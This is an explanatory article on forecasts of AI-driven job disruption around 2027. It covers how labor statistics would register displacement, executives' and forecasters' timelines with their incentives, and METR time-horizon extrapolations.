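# When AI could begin to cause widespread economic disruption: the forecasts, including 2027, and how reliable they are

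## What counts as economic disruption, and what the forecast dates refer to

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write, program, read documents and operate a computer, and employers pay office workers to do much the same things. Since 2024, AI company leaders, forecasters and economists have predicted when such systems will start to replace workers on a large scale. Some of their dates fall around 2027 and others decades later. Some economists and investors expect AI to create more work than it destroys. Most of the debate and data concern the United States, where unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026.

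A reader who asks whether AI will start to take jobs on a large scale around 2027 is asking about four dates at once:

1. The capability date, when AI can do the work at an acceptable quality and cost.
2. The adoption date, when firms actually use it for that work.
3. The displacement date, when people lose jobs, or do not get hired, because AI does the work.
4. The statistics date, when the losses are large enough to show in national figures.

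*Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on how to predict AI's effects on labor, similarly separates the tasks AI can perform from the tasks people actually give it, and both of these from changes in firms' headcount and in national employment and wages. These change at different speeds. A new tool can save a worker time almost at once, but firms take longer to reorganize and workers take longer to retrain. A forecast that AI will be capable of certain work in 2027 could therefore be right even if the unemployment rate doesn't change that year. Hiring can also change before the capability arrives, because a firm that expects AI to do its junior analysts' work next year may stop hiring them this year.

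### From a task to a lost job

A task is a single activity, and a job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. For example, a portfolio manager's job is to decide how to invest other people's money. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) breaks this job into eight tasks: sorting emails, writing emails, drafting financial models in a spreadsheet, evaluating investment research, forming investment theses, managing client relationships, coaching junior employees, and gathering information at conferences and site visits.

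Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the most cited scores, from 2023, count a task as exposed if a tool built on a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. If such a tool could do that for the manager's emails, spreadsheet models and research reading, four of the eight tasks, or 50%, would be exposed. By the 2023 scores, 80% of the US workforce had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

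People often misread those percentages as predictions of job loss. Half of a manager's tasks can get twice as fast without the firm wanting fewer managers. The scores also depend heavily on who does the scoring. Lund and colleagues, who call such scores "signals, not forecasts", describe a replication in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 rules and average exposure differed 3.6-fold.

If the manager has AI draft a financial model and then checks it, that is augmentation, meaning AI helps a person do the task. If the firm lets AI build the model with nobody involved, that is automation. Both count as adoption, the actual use of AI in paid work. Displacement is a further step, and it may affect someone other than the manager. If a junior analyst used to build the models and the firm lays off the analyst, or never hires the next one, AI has displaced a worker even though the manager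 keeps their job.

The firm might also keep the analyst. Tawil points out that a manager may still want someone who can explain the first draft, answer questions and argue about the investment. The tasks in a job depend on one another, which is one reason to expect fewer lost jobs than a count of exposed tasks suggests.

### Where displaced people appear in the statistics

The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) uses narrower definitions than everyday speech. People count as employed if they did any paid work in the survey week. They count as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and had actively looked for it in the past four weeks (people who expect recall from a layoff need not have looked). The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed, 170.7 million people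 in October 2026. The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that is unemployed. The labor force participation rate is the percentage of people aged 16 and over, excluding those in the military and in institutions, who are in the labor force. It was 61.9% in October.

The displaced analyst affects different statistics depending on what she does next. If she looks for another job, she raises the unemployment rate. If she gives up, retires early or goes back to school full time, she leaves the labor force, and her job loss shows up only in the participation rate. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job. If she picks up ten hours a week of delivery work, the bureau counts her as employed, though she may join the 4.8 million people who were working part time in October but wanted full-time work. If she takes a full-time job at half her old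 salary, the loss shows up only in wages.

The headline unemployment rate can substantially understate job losses when people stop looking for work. If 10 million people lost their jobs and all kept looking, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 9.9%. If 3 million of them stopped looking, just as many people would be out of work, but unemployment would rise to only 8.3% and participation would fall by about a percentage point.

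Labor force figures can also mislead. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November as the labor force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, which also reports a fall of 1 million over the year. The yearly figure is probably an artifact, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates each January without revising earlier months, as Berger (2026) explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. On an experimental series that corrects for this, the labor force grew by 337,000.

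Labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to owners of capital. It can fall while everyone keeps their job, if AI raises output and the gains go mostly to the owners of firms and data centers. Someone who thinks of disruption as a loss of income or bargaining power would watch labor share more closely than the unemployment rate.

Sampling error further delays the date when disruption would show up in official statistics. The smallest monthly change in employment that the household survey can reliably detect is about 650,000. The bureau's separate survey of employers can detect a change of about 122,000, but the bureau revises its estimates. It first put September 2026's job gain at 29,000, then at 60,000, and then, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026), at 3,000. If AI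 displaced 50,000 people a month, or 600,000 a year, the change would be too small to detect reliably in a single month of either survey.

### How much unemployment would count

Tawil asks researchers to settle on "decision-relevant thresholds" that would trigger stronger government action, but proposes none. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, proposed thresholds in its June 2026 Economic Policy Framework, tying its recommendations for US policy to three levels of unemployment (Anthropic, 2026).

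| Tier | Unemployment | Main responses Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline economy | About 5%, "with churn" | Capital accounts that give Americans a stake in AI-driven growth; wage insurance; training grants |
| 2. Recession-level disruption | About 10% | Expanded unemployment insurance; aid for workers in hard-hit industries; rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement |
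| 3. Transformative disruption | Above historical peaks | Sustained income support; research into new taxes and ways of sharing income |

Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because it is familiar and regularly measured, and advises governments to also watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income. The current unemployment rate is below even the first tier, which describes a fairly ordinary labor market in which workers have to change course faster than they can adapt. The second tier is a better candidate for what most people mean by disruption. Its weakness as a test of AI's effects is that a recession unrelated to AI can also produce it, as in October 2009, when US unemployment reached 10%.

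Unemployment of 10% is also the low end of the 10–20% range that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of. J News Network reports that 6.9 million people were unemployed in November. Ten percent of the bureau's labor force count of 170.7 million is 17.1 million people, about 10.2 million more than were unemployed in November. Reaching 20% would take about 27 million more than in November.

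How many people AI must displace to get there depends on how long each stays out of work. In a steady state, with as many displaced people finding jobs as losing them:

extra unemployed = people displaced per year × average years of search

If displaced workers take a year on average to find work, an extra 10.2 million unemployed people would require about 10 million displacements a year, on top of normal turnover. If they take six months, it would require about 20 million. A year would be long by recent standards. Berger reports that the median unemployed person had been searching for 12.2 weeks, and that 28% had been searching for at least 27 weeks. These figures cover searches that have not yet ended, so they cannot be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that high unemployment from AI would need either a very large flow of displaced workers or a labor market in which finding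 new work had become much harder.

Tawil cites a report in which Senator Bernie Sanders' office warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs over ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 10 million a year. Under the formula, this would be enough for 10% unemployment if job searches take a year, or about 7% if they take six months.

Unemployment would also take time to reach its steady state. Suppose displacement jumped to 10.2 million people a year on January 1, 2027, and displaced people took a year on average to find work, with the same chance of finding it each month. By the end of 2027, unemployment would have made about 63% of its eventual rise and would be near 7.8%. These calculations assume that displaced people keep looking for work and don't push anyone else out of a job when they find it.

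### The case for an early date, and who disputes it

Tawil's version of the argument for large near-term job losses has three premises: AI will become able to complete the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will then prefer it and lay off large numbers of people, and too few new jobs will appear to replace the old ones. The third premise is the reason job searches would be long in the formula above. Without it, even rapid displacement need not produce mass unemployment.

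Tawil sorts the debate's participants into three camps. The alarmed, who include Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, accept all three premises. Tawil describes their time horizon as "just a few years" in one place and roughly a decade in another, so 2027 is an early date even for this camp.

The patient group, whose best-known members are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects the same process to take several decades. It sees gaps in capability, reliability and adoption. AI struggles with long, complex tasks and does not learn on the job as people do. If it is right 99% of the time and nobody knows which 1% is wrong, someone may have to check everything, which can take nearly as long as doing the work. Adoption is also difficult because company data sits in incompatible systems, the law is unclear on who pays for an AI's mistake, and licensing rules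 reserve some tasks for people. Because of these gaps, the group doubts the "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a firm could put in a remote employee's job without redesigning the work.

The gap between AI and human professionals' capabilities has narrowed fast since Tawil wrote. Tawil's main evidence for the gap was the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. In March 2026, the best AI agent matched human professionals on 4.17% of them. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. The argument that disruption will take longer now depends more on reliability and adoption.

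The excited camp disputes the premise about new jobs. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan expect markets to create new jobs on their own. The economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think new jobs are possible, depending on how firms and governments use the technology. They point to workers moving to tasks AI cannot do, customers spending their savings from lower prices on other goods and services, and new businesses that AI makes viable. Many in this camp can accept the alarmed camp's date for when AI will reach a given capability.

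AI's effect on jobs depends largely on demand. If AI lets each lawyer do twice the work and the price of legal services halves, law firms keep the same number of lawyers only if clients buy twice as much, and Tawil doubts that companies would become twice as litigious. Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and software is close to limitless. Where demand is fixed, jobs are more likely to be lost, as when a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Both camps could also be right at different times, if adoption is slow for some years and a research breakthrough then causes sudden change.

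### Median, modal and conditional forecasts

Two people who mean the same event and hold the same beliefs about it can still name different years, because a forecast year can be either the most likely year or the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years and "never". The modal forecast, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median forecast, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, is the end of 2030. If this forecaster says "2027", they still think there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen that year.

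A conditional forecast covers only what would happen if some condition were met. Someone can reasonably believe that "if AI can do any remote job by 2027, unemployment will pass 10%" while thinking that AI probably won't have that ability by then. To forecast that both will happen, they have to multiply the chance of the condition by the chance of the outcome if the condition is met. Someone might give a 60% chance to the capability arriving by a certain date, 60% to rapid adoption if it does, and 60% to a shortage of new jobs if both happen. They should then put the chance of all three at about 22%, even though they think each step is more likely than not.

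## What AI company leaders and commentators have said about 2027

Most people who have named 2027 were predicting what AI will be able to do by then. Few have said that it will put large numbers of people out of work that year, though headlines often suggest it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said the most on the subject. He gives one date for when AI will be able to do almost all office work, and a later, much vaguer one for when people will lose that work.

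### Amodei's first dates

Amodei has in mind what he calls "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at once. He gave this definition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Powerful AI is a higher bar than a drop-in remote worker, which would only have to match a typical remote employee.

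In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, he said it would arrive possibly in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. A month later, in a submission on AI policy, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, without the earlier qualifier "possibly".

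In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei gave a timeframe for job losses, which none of these statements do. He warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. That range includes 2027, but Amodei did not single the year out.

The warning's job-loss and unemployment figures are difficult to reconcile. Reaching 10% unemployment would take another 10.2 million unemployed people. If they were half of all entry-level white-collar workers, and none found another job, about one US job in eight would have to be an entry-level white-collar job. For 20% unemployment, it would have to be one in three, which is hard to believe. Unemployment could reach the top of Amodei's range only if experienced or manual workers also lost jobs, or if there were also a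 recession.

### Why Amodei expects lost jobs

*The Adolescence of Technology* contains Amodei's fullest argument, and it starts with farming. Machines first made farmers faster. Then they did most of the work, and each farmer produced far more by concentrating on the rest. Eventually they did nearly all of it, farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same path, for four reasons:

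- AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did, and people need time to retrain and change jobs.
- It affects many similar occupations at once. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law call for much the same general abilities, so someone who loses one can usually try another. That doesn't help if AI can do all three.
- It is advancing from less able workers to more able ones. Retraining can give a person a new skill, but it is much less likely to make them generally cleverer.
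- Its gaps close quickly. Developers collect the tasks a model fails at and train the next model on them, so the leftover work that machines usually leave to people may not last.

All four mainly explain why displaced people would struggle to find new work. They explain less about how soon employers would displace workers once AI can do their work. Amodei accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI, which he says is why his window for jobs is longer than his window for powerful AI. But he thinks slow adoption will "merely buy us time". He argues that companies are adopting AI faster than any previous technology, and that startups will either help the slow ones or take their customers.

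The evidence for rapid adoption is weaker than the evidence for rapid gains in capability. Amodei can point to a decade in which models improved predictably as developers added computing power. For adoption, he cites growth rates and conversations with customers but doesn't estimate how long a bank or law firm would need to reorganize around AI. Axios was bolder and expected companies to switch from people to machines the moment AI reached human level. Its best evidence was its own hiring rule, which requires managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before the company approves the position. Rules like that could reduce hiring early, but that is far less than replacing workers overnight.

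Amodei also said in January that AI was probably not yet displacing workers. He repeated his forecast for entry-level jobs but, in discussing displacement, left out his forecast of 10–20% unemployment. In the essay, he wrote that AI "could displace" half of these jobs, while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "will disrupt" half of them. The second claim is more confident but also vaguer, because a disrupted job may still exist.

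### The last 10% of a job

In May 2026 Amodei seemed to change his position. At a briefing in New York with Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which will grow to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, interpreted this as a shift from predicting that jobs would disappear to predicting that they would multiply.

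The argument combines two older ideas. Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 90% of the work in almost no time, the remaining human work caps the gain at tenfold. The Jevons paradox comes from the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power found more uses. Whether workers keep their jobs depends on which effect is larger:

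share of jobs kept = growth in output sold ÷ growth in output per worker

If each worker produces ten times as much but customers buy only three times as much, 30% of the jobs remain. If AI then automates 99% of the work, output per worker rises a hundredfold, and sales have to rise just as much to keep the same number of jobs.

Amodei had made the same point about the last 10% in January, when he used it to describe the middle stage of farm mechanization, before machines took over the rest of the work. His May remarks were therefore less of a reversal than they sounded. He also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg points out that the reassuring version of the argument fails in that case, because new demand takes time to appear.

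By June, Amodei was emphasizing job loss again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone does to prevent it, because it replicates human thinking so broadly. He expected powerful AI if existing trends lasted another year or two, but gave no date for the job losses. Anthropic was more cautious in the policy framework it released alongside the essay, writing that it could not confidently forecast AI capabilities even a few years ahead and did not know whether any disruption would be temporary or lasting.

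Turning Amodei's phrases into calendar dates shows how the forecasts have moved:

| Statement | Powerful AI | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | No date |
| February 2025 | 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | No date |
| May 2025 | No date | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028, or considerably later | January 2027 to January 2031, if the five years start again |
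| June 2026 | June 2027 to June 2028, if trends continue | No date |

Between January and June 2026, Amodei's window for powerful AI moved back by five months, the same amount of time that had passed. "A year or two" is too vague to prove that he changed his mind, but a forecast that always starts from today is very hard to prove wrong. The May 2025 version is the fairest one to hold him to, though later coverage can make its deadline unclear. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported the warning in late November 2026. If those are the same five years, they end in May 2030, not November 2031.

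Since then Amodei has talked more about slowing down. In September 2026, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called the pace of AI development a warning sign and said "We need to slow down". In December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), he said that the risk to jobs could affect how quickly AI is deployed in the United States, though he opposed a pause by the US industry alone. His jobs forecast therefore depends partly on whether companies or governments hold back deployment to protect workers. If they do, the losses might not happen in the period he forecast, even if he was right about everything else.

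### Others who named 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did more than anyone to attach the year to remote work. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of June 2024, he estimated that growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms were each worth about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a tenfold gain a year together. He then added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use a computer and work for long stretches. On those trends he expected a jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. The result would be a drop-in remote worker. (*AI 2027*, a scenario published the following year, made the date famous.)

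Aschenbrenner is unusually explicit about how more capable AI would affect jobs. In his account, weaker AI takes work to adopt because a firm has to build tools and procedures around it, while a drop-in worker would need little of that. He thought such workers might arrive before companies had finished integrating the earlier models, which would make the economic effect a sudden jump. But he mostly assumes away the problems with data, liability and licensing that the patient group raises. AI is also not yet capable enough to be a drop-in worker. In November 2026, even the best agent fell short of professionals on most of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

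Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the forecast that falls most clearly in 2027. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that most tasks done at a computer by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months*, he based this on the exponential growth of computing power.

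"Fully automated" could mean that AI will be able to do these tasks or that firms will have handed them over to it. Computing power is evidence only that AI will be able to do them. Neither meaning implies how many people would lose their jobs, but Fortune (2026) drew a conclusion about jobs anyway, writing that graduates of law and business schools had 18 months until they were "out of luck".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that robots able to do tasks in the physical world might arrive in 2027. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but did not name a year, and he thought society would be rich enough to try new policies in response. Axios contrasted him, as an optimist, with Amodei, citing his remark that a lamplighter from the past would find today's prosperity unimaginable, while Tawil lists him with Amodei and Suleyman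 among the alarmed. Both descriptions are fair, because Altman expects heavy job losses and a better world afterward.

*AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a November 2025 podcast interview with Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who cofounded the Center for Humane Technology. The 2027 date for a jobs collapse comes largely from the headline. In the article, Harris says most industry leaders think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people's cognitive abilities, could arrive by 2027. He also predicts severe effects on jobs, comparing AI to millions of "digital immigrants" of Nobel Prize ability who work for less than the minimum wage, but the article gives no date for when they would take people's jobs.

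### Later dates from Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, was a well-known skeptic of early dates. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason.

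Patel's change of mind deserves some weight because he had published his earlier view. But even his new dates mostly fall after 2027, and they are for when AI will have certain capabilities, not for when it will disrupt the economy. Mathematics may also be a favorable case for AI because a computer can check a proof, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts and know which ones worked. Nobody can score a client meeting or a marketing plan as easily.

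Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave later dates. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Serious disruption could still come much sooner, since unemployment could reach 10% when AI had automated only a modest part of the economy. But if AI can surpass human experts only through an intelligence explosion, his forecast implies at most about a 20% chance that it will do so by the end of 2027.

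### What insiders know, and what they gain

People inside AI companies have seen models that the public hasn't. Amodei cites this as a reason for his short timeline, saying he can see how the next few months of models are shaping up. In December 2026, that knowledge reaches some way into 2027, which gives insiders an advantage over outside forecasters. For later dates, insiders mostly extrapolate from public trends.

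Their advantage is also mostly in knowing what AI can do. They can't learn from an unreleased model how many paralegals a law firm will hire next year. Anthropic does have data on which tasks its customers give to Claude, but Peter McCrory, who leads its economic research, drew a calmer conclusion from that work. He wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He and Amodei could both be right, since Amodei's window runs to 2030, but McCrory's forecast is more specific about unemployment in 2027.

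Agreement among insiders doesn't add much evidence either. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes it as the "near-consensus opinion" at the top AI companies that most people will soon lose their jobs to AI. People at these companies work with the same few models, and someone who thought AGI was decades away would have had less reason to join. Commentators then adopt the insiders' view. Harris took his date from industry leaders and borrowed Amodei's phrase for powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a data center".

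Some forecasters also have a financial interest in predicting rapid change. A company that persuades employers that AI will soon do a junior analyst's work can sell them AI now, and investors will pay more for a business that might receive part of what the world spends on wages. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells an AI assistant for office work. Anthropic was still unprofitable in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that it had told investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios noted that Amodei gave his May 2025 warning after a day on stage promoting his company's products. Amodei knows that critics accuse him of "hyping it up", and he answers that they should ask what happens if the warnings are right.

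Warning people about their jobs is an odd way to sell a product, because it invites taxes, regulation and public anger. Amodei suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model should go to the government for redistribution, which he admitted was against his economic interest. Anthropic has since committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship program, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the announcement that accompanied Amodei's essay. President Trump said in June 2026 that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei rejects calls from others in the industry for "better marketing" of AI, but those calls suggest that frightening people is not good for business.

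The timing of the softer messages also suggests that commercial interests influence what executives say. In June 2026, IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Amodei, Altman and other executives had begun to talk less about unemployment and more about productivity and new opportunities as their companies prepared to go public. Lichtenberg raised a similar suspicion about the May remarks, suggesting that Amodei may have learned something new or that the gloomier message may have become too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. But candor can also benefit a company whose reputation rests on being the responsible developer.

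This defense works better for insiders' forecasts of job losses than for their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. A company can gain if investors believe that powerful AI will arrive in 2027, but it can lose if voters believe that AI will take their jobs. So there is more reason to suspect insiders of predicting powerful AI too early than of exaggerating unemployment. Their unemployment forecasts may be sincere, but they know little about unemployment that a labor economist doesn't.

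## Extrapolating from measured AI capability

Aschenbrenner reached 2027 by extending trends in AI progress, and outsiders can do the same with the measurements that independent testers publish. Many forecasters rely on METR, a nonprofit that measures the time horizons of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Extending the trend in time horizons gives an estimated date when AI could complete tasks of a given length, but only for the kinds of work METR tests, which are mostly software. Forecasting job losses from that date requires several more assumptions.

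### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon of 16 hours does not mean that an AI works alone for 16 hours. The hours measure how hard a task is, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

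1. Collect tasks that a computer can score. The first version had 170. They ranged from picking a file out of a list (three seconds) to converting data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a program for testing trades run 30 times faster (eight hours).
2. Time people on the same tasks. METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the average time of those who succeeded. (METR uses the geometric mean, which a few very slow attempts distort less.)
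3. Run the AI. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
5. Read off the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and do the same for 80%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ H)^β)

T is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, T ÷ H is 1 and the chance of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

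OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), and the 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate.

A 50% success rate partly reflects a mix of tasks that the AI can do and tasks that it can't. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Such an AI is more useful to a firm than one that succeeds at random half the time, because the firm can learn which tasks to give it.

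### From doubling times to dates

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

H(t) = H0 × 2^((t − t0) ÷ d)

where H0 is the horizon on the starting date t0, and d is the doubling time. To find out when the horizon will reach a target, count the doublings needed, which is log2(target ÷ H0), and multiply by d. (Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development, as in the AI Futures Model, let d shrink over time.)

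Kwa and colleagues chose as their target tasks that take a person 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. New employees often start creating value for a company after about a month, so an AI that could complete month-long tasks might also be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. Using data up to early 2025, they estimated that AI would reach this target in mid-2029, with an 80% range of about two years. The range accounted for noise in the data but not for a change in the trend. They wrote that AI could reach the target in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster progress of 2024 and early 2025 continued.

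A year later, the starting point was much higher, as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. How long that takes depends on the years used to estimate the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update with 228 tasks, gives three estimates, and METR's measurements in November 2026 provide a fourth.

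| Trend | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon, from 16 hours in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | Late January 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Late June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Early February 2027 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | Mid-April 2027 |

The choice of trend alone moves the date by a year. The starting point is also uncertain, because 16 hours was the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. It is a minimum for Mythos Preview, and the true figure could be much higher. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which makes them a poor basis for extrapolation. (METR also corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, after it had published the first three doubling times.)

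METR has since added much longer tasks, and it published its newest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with horizons still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Starting from 40 hours on November 20, a 167-hour horizon is 2.1 doublings away. It would arrive in early July 2027 at the recent pace, or in late December 2027 if horizons double every 196 days. Both dates should be somewhat earlier, since GPT-6 Astra came out before METR published its results.

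So far, AI time horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend predicted. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days predicts a horizon of about 13 hours in November 2026, a third of what METR found. Professional forecasters have also guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

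Extrapolating from the latest jump can also overestimate progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 87 hours, based on its scores on other tests. It calculated that if horizons then doubled every month, by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do tasks that take a person more than five years. The author thought this unlikely, and METR's November figure was far lower, at a working week.

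### Errors in the measurements

The longest tasks matter most for a forecast about 2027, and METR has the least data on them. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, it timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the length of the others. This makes the results for the best models very uncertain. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

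Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertainty about those times included. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, being wrong about them by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about four months. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noisy task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, which would delay the date by about two months.

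A mistake about the trend itself would matter more. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models moved through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so their horizons may have grown fast in those years partly because the gains were easier to make. But horizons have since kept doubling at a similar rate on tasks of many hours, which suggests that most of the speedup was real.

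### From software tasks to jobs

If the forecast is right and AI reaches a 167-hour horizon in 2027, the best agents would complete about half of METR's month-long software tasks. That would be remarkable, but it wouldn't mean they could do half of a programmer's job, let alone half of an accountant's.

The tests cover only a small part of the economy. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of the effort that goes into AI benchmarks concerns topics such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations have 3.5% of US jobs. Time horizons also differ enormously between kinds of work. A January note by METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which an AI operates software by looking at the screen, than for coding. If visual computer use improves at the same rate as coding, it will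 reach any given horizon about 19 to 24 months later at the recent pace, or roughly three to three and a half years later at the slower one. The gap may have narrowed since the note was published.

How long a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI can fail at simple spatial reasoning that takes a person moments, but can quickly finish some work that would take a person an extremely long time.

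METR's human times also come from people who were new to the work. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real tasks from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI performed as the contractors' times would predict. By that measure, a horizon of 40 hours would correspond to only about two to eight hours of work for an experienced employee, and this lower figure is the one that would matter to an employer deciding whether to replace that employee.

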